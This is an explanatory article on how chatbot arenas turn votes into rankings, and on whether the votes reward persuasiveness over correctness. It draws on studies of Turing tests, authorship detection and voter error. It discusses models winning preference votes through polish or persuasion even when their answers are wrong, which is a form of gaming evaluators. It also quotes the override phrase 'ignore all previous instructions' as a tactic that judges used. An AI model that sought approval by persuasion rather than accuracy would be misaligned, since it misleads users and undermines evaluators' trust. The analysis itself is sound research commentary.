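# Human votes in chatbot arenas, and whether they reward persuasiveness

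## How does an arena turn votes into a ranking?

A preference arena is a public website where people compare two anonymous chatbot answers to the same prompt and vote for the one they prefer. The site pools the votes into a ranking of the large language models that wrote the answers. The largest such site, Arena, began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. AI developers now cite its rankings when they release new models.

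Critics suspect that the votes reward persuasiveness, meaning skill at making readers believe or approve of answers whether or not they are right. Readers can see at once whether an answer is long, tidy, friendly or confident, but they often can't quickly check whether it is right. A model could therefore climb the ranking by becoming more persuasive, without getting better at tasks with checkable results. How far this happens depends partly on what a vote records and how the ranking is calculated from the votes.

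Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) say in *Chatbot Arena* that they built the site to address the limits of most language model tests, or benchmarks, which give every model the same fixed questions with known answers. These tests are cheap to run and anyone can repeat them, but their questions are seldom open-ended and can leak into the text from which models learn. Many everyday requests also have no settled right answer. An arena uses fresh questions and human preferences instead of an answer key.

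### What a voter does

In each comparison, called a battle, a visitor types any prompt, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side without names. The visitor chooses one answer, or presses "tie" or "both are bad". Visitors who cannot decide after one exchange can keep talking to both models until they can. The site reveals the names only after the vote.

Chiang and colleagues preferred comparisons to ratings on a scale because they saw no good way to make a crowd of strangers grade by the same standard. They also kept the models anonymous, since voters may favour an answer because they know it comes from a famous company. Their filter removes conversations that mention a model or company by name. Arena has two other modes, in which users pick the models by name. In June 2025 the site, then called LMArena, explained that votes from those modes do not count towards any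 ranking.

Between April 2023 and January 2024, about 90,000 people cast about 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each. The average prompt was 95 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), the average answer was 269, and the average conversation lasted 1.3 turns. A typical voter therefore compared two answers, each a few paragraphs long, to a single question. 77% of the conversations were in English and 5% were in Chinese, the next most common language.

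Voters on the site choose by whatever criterion they like and don't have to give a reason. One person votes for the answer that fixed their spreadsheet, another for the one that was more pleasant to read, and both votes count the same. LMArena sees this variety as a strength. It doesn't pay voters, and it argues that their votes are of high quality because they come from genuine interest. But an interested voter may still be unable to tell which of two answers is correct.

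### From research project to company

LMSYS, the research collective that started Chatbot Arena, moved it to a separate website in September 2024. In *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024), LMSYS presented the move as a step towards independence. The project became a company in 2025 and raised $100 million in seed funding. In January 2026 it changed its name from LMArena to Arena and described its new purpose as measuring AI "for real-world use".

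The company makes its money from AI Evaluations, a service launched in September 2025 that sells detailed analyses of the votes to businesses and AI developers, including developers whose models Arena ranks. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that by June 2026 the service was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year from customers who pay by use. A $200 million funding round in October 2026 valued the company at $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*, 2026).

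By June 2026, Arena (2026) counted more than 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, or about one vote for every eight or nine conversations. This suggests that only a minority of people who chat also vote, although some of the conversations took place in modes without anonymous battles. The site now keeps separate rankings for text, web development, images, video, search and other uses. The text ranking, which is the best known and most relevant here, used 9,241,799 votes for 427 models as of 22 November 2026.

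Other arenas work the same way. The French government opened compar:IA in October 2024, chiefly because training data in French are scarce. In *compar:IA*, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by 7 February 2026, with about 89% of the data in French. Visitors need no account. After each vote, the site names the two models and estimates how much energy their answers used. Since November 2025, compar:IA has also published a ranking, using the same family of statistical models as Arena. Termignon and colleagues call the positions in it "indicative rather than definitive", because they depend on who chooses to take part and what those people ask. Arena's ranking has the same limitation, because its users are more numerous but equally self-selected.

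### From votes to scores

Counting wins would make a poor ranking because a model that happened to meet weak opponents would place above a better one that met strong opponents. The site also can't rely on head-to-head results for each pair of models, because 427 models make 90,951 pairs, and even nine million votes, spread evenly, would leave only about 100 for each pair.

Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives every competitor a single number for its strength and predicts the winner of a contest from the difference between two strengths. Arena puts these strengths on a scale that comes from chess, and the result is a model's Arena score. If the gap is A's score minus B's, then

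P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

The formula gives 50% for a gap of zero and 10/11, or odds of ten to one, for a gap of 400. Smaller leads mean much less than people tend to expect from a league table. A lead of 15 points corresponds to winning about 52% of battles, 30 points to 54%, and 100 points to 64%.

Chiang and colleagues write the same relation using the natural exponential function, with each unit equal to about 174 points on the chess scale. On either scale, only differences between scores matter, because adding 500 points to every model's score would not change any prediction. A score of 1,500 is therefore uninformative without another score to compare it with.

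To find the scores, a computer starts from a trial set and uses the formula to calculate the probability of each vote that users cast. It then adjusts the scores until the whole record of votes is as probable as possible, a method called maximum likelihood estimation. This method also uses indirect evidence. Suppose A beats B in 60% of their battles and B beats C in 60% of theirs. The odds are 1.5 to 1 in both cases, and on this scale odds multiply, so A should beat C at 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time, even if users have never compared A and C directly. Chains of such comparisons put models from 2023 and 2026 on the same scale.

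Earlier versions of the site used the Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players. Elo updates the two players' ratings after each game, so the order of the games affects the result. Chiang and colleagues switched to the Bradley–Terry model because fitting all the votes together gives better estimates, though many people still call the scores Elo ratings. Another reason, according to Arena's *FAQ*, is that the model can easily include more variables. Arena uses this for style control, which adjusts scores for measured differences in presentation, such as length. The company has also released its ranking code in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, so outsiders can run the same calculation on any votes they have.

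Every score has a margin of error, which can be large when there are only a hundred votes. If model A wins 60 of 100 battles against model B, its estimated lead is 400 × log₁₀(60/40), or about 70 points. The usual 95% margin on that lead is also about 70 points (1.96 × 174 / √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4)). The true lead could therefore plausibly be anything from almost nothing to 140 points, and A's true win rate anything from barely over 50% to 69%.

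The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so halving it takes four times as many votes. Against an equal opponent, the margin is roughly 680 points divided by the square root of the vote count, so a margin of 10 points takes about 4,600 votes and a margin of 5 takes roughly 18,500.

### How close the leaders are

Arena's public page lists scores without margins, but IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of Arena's rankings, includes the margins. The table below shows the digest's figures for the text ranking in the week of 23 to 29 November 2026. The word after each model's name is the setting it ran at, and the last column applies the formula above to the leader's gap over each rival.

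| Rank | Model | Developer | Score | Margin | Votes | Leader's expected win rate against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | Google | 1,527 | ±10 | 4,255 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | Google | 1,520 | ±5 | 28,856 | 51% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | Google | 1,512 | ±8 | 5,611 | 52% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Max) | Meta | 1,512 | ±6 | 17,102 | 52% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | Anthropic | 1,507 | ±6 | 18,959 | 53% |
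| 6 | Claude Fable 5 (High) | Anthropic | 1,504 | ±4 | 45,277 | 53% |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | Anthropic | 1,503 | ±3 | 84,109 | 53% |
| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | Anthropic | 1,502 | ±8 | 5,842 | 54% |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | Anthropic | 1,502 | ±5 | 22,920 | 54% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | Anthropic | 1,501 | ±4 | 64,030 | 54% |

The first ten models are within 26 points of each other. In a hundred battles with no ties, the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, should win about 54 against the tenth-placed model. Scores are even closer together further down. The thirtieth model scored 1,482, which is 19 points below the tenth, or about one point per place. The leader should beat it 56% of the time.

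The published margins agree with the square-root rule to within 1.5 points for all ten models, so the worked example is a fair guide to the real table. The margins also leave the order of the models uncertain. Since November 2025, Arena has given each model both a raw rank, which is its place in the list of scores with no ties, and a rank spread, which runs from the best to the worst place consistent with the margins. A model's best place is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst place is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. By the rounded figures in the table, Gemini 4 Carbon could be anywhere from first to fourth, any of the top four could be first, and the tenth model could be fourth.

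Chiang and colleagues originally let models share a rank when the data didn't clearly show which was better. Under that rule, four models would have tied for first place here. The raw rank always produces a single winner, which is convenient for announcements but reflects the evidence less accurately.

The gaps were narrower still at the start of autumn. For the week of 31 August to 6 September, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) showed the top ten within 15 points of each other. The margins of error were 5 and 4 points for the top two models and ranged from 3 to 11 across the ten. Claude Fable 5 was first with 1,507. By late November its score had fallen three points, which was within its margin of error, and it ranked sixth, mostly because new models had entered above it.

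Comparing the two dates also gives a rough test of the margins. Three models in the September top ten, Claude Fable 5.1, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, had only a few thousand votes and margins of 9 to 11 points. On the text ranking that Arena (2026) published on 22 November, their scores had moved by 2, 6 and 4 points respectively, all within those margins. Three cases are weak evidence, but the scores appear to be reasonable estimates of how often voters will prefer one model to another. However, more votes cannot reduce the uncertainty about whether voters prefer the better answer.

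### Where the assumptions strain

Turning votes into a single ranking assumes that each model has one strength, that votes are independent, and that the choice of which models meet does not distort the result. None of these assumptions holds exactly. Chiang and colleagues knew this and calculated margins of error with the "sandwich" estimator, which remains valid in large samples when the Bradley–Terry formula is only an approximation. These margins describe the uncertainty in the best-fitting scores, but those scores may still be a poor summary of how the models compare.

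An arena gives each model a single score, but models differ in what they are good at, so the score depends on the mix of prompts. For example, A might beat B in 64% of battles over programming questions and in 40% of all others. If a quarter of the prompts are about programming, A wins 46% overall and trails by 28 rating points, but if half of them are, it wins 52% and leads by 14.

Arena's separate rankings show the same thing with real votes. In late November, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked eighth for text and first for web development, where Gemini 4 Carbon ranked fourth. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked sixth for web development but was not in the text top ten. Scores are also more spread out in web development, where the top ten span 77 points. The first model there should beat the tenth 61% of the time, compared with 54% for text. One possible reason is that voters can easily see when a web page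 doesn't work but may miss a flaw in a paragraph of advice. The vote totals alone cannot confirm this, because the two rankings also differ in who votes and which models compete.

**How ties count.** The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't account for ties, which have made up over a third of Chatbot Arena's data. The common remedy is to count a tie as half a win for each side, which treats it as evidence that the two models are equally strong. But models of unequal strength often tie because the question is easy. If someone asks for the capital of France, a strong model and a weak one will both answer correctly, and the voter will reasonably press "tie". If we add 50 ties on easy questions to the earlier example of 60 wins to 40, A has the equivalent of 85 wins out of 150. Its rating lead drops from 70 points to 47, although nobody has learned anything new about hard questions.

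Data from three arenas support this reading of draws. Skipping the update after a draw makes all four rating systems tested better at predicting the outcomes of battles, by 1 to 3% in relative terms. Draws are also 1.37 times as likely on very easy questions, and 1.35 times as likely on highly objective ones, as on others. The gain in accuracy is small, so draws may still carry some information about the models. The link with objective questions matters more for the charge that arenas reward persuasiveness. If questions with a definite answer end in draws more often, then the votes that separate models come disproportionately from questions without one, where the wording of an answer can more easily decide the vote.

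**Independent votes.** The margins are also calculated as if each vote were independent. But a person who dislikes emoji and votes two hundred times brings the same bias to every vote. Group use raises a similar problem. Teachers use compar:IA in schools and universities, and one workshop format that Termignon and colleagues describe is built around discussing the answers together. Thirty people who discuss two answers before voting contribute fewer than thirty independent opinions. Where this happens often, the true margins are wider than the published ones, though how much wider is hard to judge from the vote totals.

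Chiang and colleagues' method favoured pairs of models for which one more vote would reduce the uncertainty most, and these tend to be closely matched. To compensate, they weighted each vote by the inverse of the chance that the site would choose that pair, so a vote on a pair half as likely to appear as another counted twice as much. LMArena has said it also shows new and high-ranking models more often, partly so that new scores settle quickly and partly because users want to try those models. It also lets developers test unreleased models under code names.

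Some models can appear far more often than others for a short time. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, sent 100 prompts to the site on 13 October 2024 and found that 20% of the answers came from one family of models, Yi-Lightning, which its developer released two days later. If the Bradley–Terry formula were exactly true, uneven pairing would affect only the margins of error. Because the formula is an approximation, a model's score depends partly on which opponents it met, and the correction for this is only as accurate as its weights.

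Some voters click without reading. To simulate this, Zhao and colleagues took a public set of 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models, replaced some with random votes, and recalculated the ranking. With 10% random votes, one of their three test models rose from 39th to 34th place, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed at 21st. With 1%, the largest change was two places.

Random votes pull every win rate towards 50%. If a tenth of the votes are random, a true rate of 60% becomes 59%, and a lead of 70 points shrinks to 63. If careless voters are spread evenly over the models, this compresses the scale but leaves the order largely unchanged. The changes of place come from chance, which could move ratings a lot in this experiment because the three test models together appeared in fewer than a tenth of the battles. By the square-root rule, that implies margins of error of at least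 about 16 points. Today's text ranking has well over a hundred times as many votes, so random clicking on the same scale should disturb it far less. But places below the top ten are only a point apart, so even a small disturbance could move a model five places.

Nobody knows what share of votes is careless. Zhao and colleagues found no study of how ordinary arena users behave, and they doubt that a site could identify careless votes, because careful people disagree so much. They asked four computer science students to rate answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system, on aspects including reasoning, organisation and writing style. The students had clear guidelines and unlimited time. Their agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Four students are a very small sample, and the task differed from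 an arena vote.

Chiang and colleagues reported that arena votes agreed well with those of expert raters. The two findings can both be right if agreement depends on the kind of question, since Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose subjective ones. They regard disagreement on such questions as more than noise, because a split over two answers is a fair sign that the models do about equally well on requests of that kind. The disagreement becomes a problem when such requests crowd out the ones on which models really differ.

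Some people may also vote dishonestly to raise a model they favour, and arenas run checks meant to catch them.

When two models are nearly level, very few votes decide which ranks higher. If A has won 5,014 of 10,000 battles with B, it leads by about one point. Deleting 29 of A's wins, fewer than three votes in a thousand, would put B ahead. Reversing a three-point lead would take 87 deletions, still under 1% of the votes. In a full ranking, each score also depends on battles against hundreds of other models, so the exact numbers would differ, but a small share of the votes would still decide close placings. In the November table, fourth and fifth place are five points apart, and most neighbouring models are closer. A modest change in who voted that month, or a slightly different rule for discarding suspect votes, could reorder much of the top ten without any model having improved.

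A gap of 100 points between models with thousands of votes each reflects a real and fairly stable preference, since it is far larger than chance or a few careless users could produce. The rankings are harder to interpret at the top, which gets the most publicity. There, a rise of two or three percentage points in win rate can move a model from tenth place to near first, and a slight general preference for a certain tone or layout could cause that rise as easily as a gain in capability could.

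### Votes as training data

Developers also use such comparisons to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer uses human comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts which answer people will prefer. The developer then has a chatbot write answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula too, but with a strength for each answer instead of each chatbot.

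Termignon and colleagues list this kind of training among the main uses of compar:IA's public data. In a survey of 25 people who had asked for access, 32% said they used the data to train models. LMArena said in 2025 that it shares some of its data with the developers of the models it ranks, to help them improve those models from its users' point of view.

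## Can judges tell a model from a person, or one model from another?

Ranking models by votes and training models on votes both depend on what people can perceive when they compare two answers. People might notice that a machine wrote a text, recognise which model wrote it, or judge which of two models is more capable. These abilities are separate, though easily confused, and ranking models by capability requires only the last. Someone could judge capability well but be bad at recognising who or what wrote a text, or the reverse, so failing to spot a chatbot in conversation doesn't prove that people can't rank chatbots.

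### Telling a machine from a person

In the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and decides which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the test in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* with 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. Judges messaged the person and the machine at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, and a typical game had eight messages.

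The machines were three language models and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. All three language models played with a minimal instruction to convince the judge that they were human. Two also played with the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table shows how often judges took each machine for the human.

| Machine | Instruction | Students | Prolific | Overall |
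|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Minimal | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | None | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 passed for human more often than the real humans did. The persona changed how the model wrote without making it any more capable, and it raised the win rate from 36% to 73%. Against the same opponents, that would be a gain of about 270 points on Arena's scale. These judges had to pick the human, whereas Arena voters pick the better answer, but the experiment shows how much presentation can change people's verdicts when they go by impression.

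The judges relied mostly on impressions. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned style of language (27%) and the flow of the conversation (23%). Few judges typed nonsense or tried tricks such as "ignore all previous instructions", but those who did were the most successful. Verdicts were also unusually accurate when judges judged a witness human because it didn't know something, so a display of knowledge could count against a machine.

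More time did not help the judges. In a repeat with 205 people and 15-minute conversations, they took GPT-5 with the persona for the human in 59% of games, Llama with the persona in 56%, and ELIZA in 17%.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected Finnish judges to do better, because models are trained on far less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. In 36 games in May 2026, judges facing ChatGPT 5.2 were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. Judges who relied on language were wrong more often than right, because they took slang and missing commas as signs of a human, and the model also used slang and left out commas. Judges did better when they tested for known weaknesses of language models. With so few games, the comparisons between strategies are only suggestive.

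Judges could be failing because machine and human texts no longer differ, or because people miss real differences. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, separated the two explanations in experiments with 3,824 people. Each judge saw pairs of short answers to questions about stories involving irony, deception or misunderstanding. In each pair, a person had written one answer and GPT-4 or GPT-5 the other. A simple statistical model using only features such as length, typos and punctuation could tell the human answers from GPT-4's 98% of the time and from GPT-5's 93% of the time.

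People beat chance too, but by much less with the newer model. Their sensitivity scores, where 0 means guessing, fell from 1.36 with GPT-4 to 0.77 with GPT-5 when they picked out the machine, and from 1.10 to 0.27 when they picked out the person. GPT-5, acting as the judge, scored about 2 on both tasks, so most of the evidence was still in the text. GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, and judges used that clue correctly. GPT-5's answers were closer to human length, and judges made little use of the remaining clues, such as dense punctuation.

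People also could not reliably tell news articles by humans from those by six language models. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people. Their accuracy declined after about 30 articles, which the researchers put down to fatigue.

But some people are very good at telling model writing from human writing. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid nine freelancers to read articles of under 1,000 words, half by journalists and half by models working from the same headlines. Four of the nine rarely or never used chatbots for writing. They flagged 57% of the machine articles but also about half of the human ones, which is close to guessing, yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The other five frequently used chatbots for writing. They caught 93% of the machine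 articles and wrongly flagged under 5% of the human ones.

The five frequent users then read 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong about one. The vote stayed accurate even when a model had reworded the articles or tried to make them sound human. The five looked for words that chatbots overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", and for formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings, while less experienced readers suspected any fancy word or neutral tone. But one of the five caught only 5 of 30 articles by OpenAI's o1-pro, and none of the 30 that o1-pro had disguised, because that reader relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author. Russell and colleagues had recruited four of the five because their backgrounds resembled that of a reader who had done very well early on, so the results show what practised readers can do but give little indication of how common such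 readers are.

Jones and Bergen found no link between chatbot use and accuracy. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that an experienced reader finds many clues in a long article in a model's ordinary style, but hardly any in a few short messages in borrowed slang. Arena answers are closer to the articles, since they are often several paragraphs long and the models are not pretending to be anyone. Regular arena users probably know chatbots' habits well, but both answers in a battle come from machines, so this knowledge doesn't help them judge which is better.

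People can also be wrong about who wrote something and still prefer the machine's work. An early example is Porter and Machery's *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), which used the long-outdated ChatGPT-3.5. According to Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare*, 1,634 people each read five poems by a famous poet and five by the chatbot in that poet's style. They identified the author correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

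In a second experiment, 696 other people rated poems on 14 qualities, including beauty, rhythm and originality. Participants who were told nothing about authorship rated the chatbot's poems more highly, according to Nature Asia's summary. Participants who were told that a poem was by AI gave lower ratings on 13 of the qualities, whether a person or the chatbot had written it. Porter and Machery suspect that readers liked the chatbot's poems because they were easier to understand, and that they mistook the difficulty of the human poems for machine incoherence. The computer scientist Ernest Davis had a low opinion of the readers' taste, and titled his reply *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024).

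The journalist Max Read, in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* (2026), points out that a score below chance means readers saw a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. He also suggests that people first guess from style which text is human, then prefer that text because they think a person wrote it. If so, many preference tests measure people's beliefs about how machines write.

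That may be true of poetry, but *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) found evidence against it in another field. People compared answers by therapists and language models, and their ability to identify the author did not predict their ratings. In an arena, Read's mechanism could work only in a weaker form, with voters favouring whichever answer sounds less like a chatbot.

### Telling which model wrote an answer

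Software can tell language models apart by their writing. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to 2024 versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each and tested it on 1,000 more. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

To find out where the differences lie, they altered the answers in various ways and trained a new classifier on each altered set.

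| What happened to the answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Formatting and punctuation removed, words shuffled | 88.9% |
| All text blanked out, only the layout kept | 73.1% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |

A model can usually be identified from its vocabulary alone, even with the words in random order. ChatGPT often used "certainly" and "overall", and Claude often used "according to the text". Formatting alone is also a strong clue, because Claude used bold text and headings less than the others. But removing the formatting barely lowers the accuracy of identification, so an arena could not restore anonymity that way. Accuracy stays above 90% even after paraphrase or translation, which replace most of the wording, so the models must also differ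 in what they include and how much detail they give.

These differences don't follow capability. Four versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, were much harder to tell apart, with 59.8% accuracy where guessing would give 25%. The largest is considerably more capable than the smallest, but they share a style. Style can also pass from one model to another. When Sun and colleagues trained two different base models on the same ChatGPT conversations, the accuracy of telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. A weaker model can therefore sound a lot like the stronger model whose answers it learned from.

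By late 2026, a voter could paste both sides of a battle into a chatbot and ask which models wrote them, without needing a special classifier. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, showed chatbots a single short story, news article or opinion piece and asked who had written it. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for 98% of the texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For eight other developers, they were right at most 35% of the time, perhaps because those developers train on output from the first three companies' models. They usually mistook Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, for Claude. These figures may not hold in an arena, because chat answers are a different kind of text and naming the exact model is harder than naming the company.

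Unaided people are much worse at it. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles* reports that when Sun and the other researchers tried the task themselves, with only two models to choose between, they were right 60 to 70% of the time. That is better than guessing but far below the classifier, which scored at least 97% on every pair of the five chatbots. The researchers were a small group who had studied the subject, so they are not a representative sample. Sometimes a single habit is enough to identify a model. Refactoring English's *Which Design Doc Did a Human Write?* reports that in a quiz about software design documents, one reader recognised Claude Opus because it estimated how many hours each stage of the work would take.

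Arena voting is blind in that the site hides the models' names, but the answers still contain clues to which model wrote them. Image arenas have the same weakness. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) notes that a participant could use a trained classifier to guess which generator made each picture, then vote for or against that generator.

Even if voters are poor at recognising models, their guesses could affect a close ranking. Suppose two models are equally good, and one voter in ten always votes for whichever answer seems to come from a favourite company, guessing correctly 65% of the time. The favourite then wins 51.5% of battles and leads by about 10 points, the distance between third and eighth place in the November table. Fans of the rival would counteract this, so the effect depends on how much larger one group is than the other.

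### Telling which model is more capable

Comparing a new model with its predecessor should be an easy test of whether judges can tell models apart, because there is usually independent reason to think the new one is more capable. On 27 February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a much larger model than those before it. Andrej Karpathy, one of the company's founders, expected it to improve in world knowledge, creativity, analogies and humour, so he wrote five amusing prompts and put both models' answers to a vote on X, calling the experiment "LM Arena Lite". Kowatek's *Industry observers say GPT-4.5 is an "odd" model, question its price* reproduces a post in which he explained that each poll followed an image of the two unnamed answers and that he would reveal the names after eight hours.

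GPT-4.5 lost four of the five polls to the older model, which Karpathy called GPT-4. On the first three questions, GPT-4.5 got 56%, 43% and 35% of the votes, according to Blockchain News' *Comparative Analysis of User Preferences Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5*. Karpathy had preferred GPT-4.5 every time, and TBPN Digest's *GPT-4.5 reviewed 10x more compute but is the improvement worth it* (2025) reports that he attributed the difference to "high taste".

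The polls are weak evidence about the models, however many people voted, because everyone judged the same five pairs of answers. If both models were equally likely to win any given question, GPT-4.5 would win at most one of the five about 19% of the time. Karpathy also chose the prompts, and the voters were people who happened to see his posts. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* reports the opposite result from the company's own testers, who preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o in 57%, 63% and 57% of queries in three comparisons.

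The polls are more informative about how hard judging is. Either most voters missed a quality that Karpathy could see, or he has unusual tastes. We can't tell which from the votes, because a joke has no correct answer to check them against. Finding out whether GPT-4.5 was more capable would require giving both models tasks with checkable results.

The release of GPT-5 in August 2025 led to a similar experiment. OpenAI withdrew its older models from ChatGPT at the same time, and according to Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations, some users complained that GPT-4o had been warm and personable while GPT-5 was stiff. An anonymous developer then built a website where people could choose between unlabelled answers from the two models over several rounds and see at the end which model they had favoured.

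VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* reported that a slight majority of the people who posted their results had preferred GPT-5. These people chose both to take the test and to post their results, so the split could easily be different among ordinary users. The site also used GPT-5 without its "thinking" mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering. This made the comparison of conversational style fair, but it left out much of what GPT-5 could do.

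Informal tests of rival companies' models are no more conclusive. In AI Blew My Mind's *We Blind-Tested ChatGPT vs Claude vs Gemini* (2026), more than 100 readers voted in each of eight rounds. Claude won four, Gemini three and ChatGPT one. If the three were equally likely to win each round, one of them would still win at least four of the eight about 74% of the time.

Arenas avoid this problem by collecting votes on millions of different prompts. But a tie may mean that the two answers are equally good or that the voter couldn't tell which was better. Someone who shared the crowd's 54% preference for the first model over the tenth would need around 600 battles between the two to be reasonably sure of it from their own votes. If the models were 100 rating points apart, about 50 battles would be enough. The average voter casts only a few votes, so hardly any could have detected the preference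 that the ranking reflects.

Pooling votes makes small preferences measurable, but it doesn't ensure that they favor the more capable model. Suppose model A answers 95% of prompts correctly and model B 90%, so B makes twice as many mistakes. If their mistakes are unrelated, exactly one of them is right on 14% of prompts. On the other 86%, both are right or both are wrong, so voters can't choose between them on correctness. If voters always picked the right answer when only one was right, and otherwise split evenly, A would win 52.5% of battles and lead by 17 rating points. If they noticed only half the mistakes, its lead would be 9 points.

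Style, by contrast, is visible in every battle. If one voter in twenty always chose B for its friendlier tone, B would tie with A even if the other voters caught every mistake.

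## What would it mean for a ranking to reward persuasiveness?

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) write in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that preference leaderboards seem to "measure the persuasiveness of outputs to typical users on typical queries" rather than how well models perform in long tasks with real consequences. They have no data on persuasion. Instead, they cite other researchers' findings that some developers privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the best, and that the site showed proprietary models more often than others. Such practices could help a developer fit its models to voters' tastes, but they aren't evidence of what those tastes are.

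An undated forum post, *what is lmarena actually measuring*, suggests that persuasiveness raised the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's R1, based on their unusually high scores and poor results on Spiral-Bench, a test related to chatbots' encouragement of delusions. The post extends an older trend, in which leading models' scores rose by about 159 points a year, and finds Gemini 2.5 Pro 71 points above the line and R1 43 points above it. But GPT-5 was also 24 to 36 points above the line, and the author knew of no recent leading model on or below it. The post offers other explanations, including the arrival of models that reason before answering and changes to the site's methods. The persuasiveness explanation is a conjecture, and the author asks for experiments.

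Which experiments would help depends on what "persuasiveness" means, and critics use the word for at least three complaints.

In the mildest sense, a ranking rewards persuasiveness if voters like clear presentation. This need not be a fault, because an answer that puts the command you need on its own line is more useful than one that buries it in the fourth paragraph. When LMSYS (2024) introduced style control, it conceded that what counts as a confounder (a factor that distorts a comparison) is "to some extent up to our interpretation". Researchers can test whether presentation wins votes by varying an answer's layout while keeping its content fixed, or by estimating the effect from past votes. To show that voters are wrong to care about presentation, they would also have to find that the preferred answers leave readers no better off, for example no quicker at finishing a task and no better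 at understanding the subject.

A more serious complaint is that voters accept wrong answers because they are well written. To test this, researchers need questions with known answers, and plain and polished versions of wrong answers that contain the same error. The complaint is right if polish raises the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that voters accept as right. A high false positive rate alone would not be enough, since voters might miss the same errors in plain answers.

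The third complaint is that models change what voters believe. Researchers measure this by asking people for their opinion before and after they read an answer, and comparing the change with that of a control group. Arenas can't measure it because they record only the vote. Some requests, such as one for a birthday poem, involve no belief to change. Someone who asks about immigration may vote for the answer that changed their mind or for the one they already agreed with. Even if models were proven to change beliefs, we would learn little about the ranking unless the models with the largest effects also won more votes than their capability could explain.

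### How a polished wrong answer can win

A simple model with invented numbers shows when voters' failure to notice errors would matter. In it, voters compare a plain correct answer with a polished wrong one. A share d of them spot the error and vote for the correct answer. The rest can't tell which is right and favour the polished answer 60 to 40, so the wrong answer gets 0.6 × (1 − d) of the votes.

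| Voters who spot the error | Votes for the wrong answer | Its lead in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | +70 |
| 10% | 54% | +28 |
| One in six | 50% | 0 |
| 30% | 42% | −56 |
| 50% | 30% | −147 |

The wrong answer wins when fewer than one voter in six spots the error. This threshold depends on how strongly the other voters favour polish. If they favoured the polished answer 55 to 45, the threshold would be one in eleven, and if they favoured it 80 to 20, it would be three in eight. If more than half of the voters spot the error, the wrong answer loses however polished it is.

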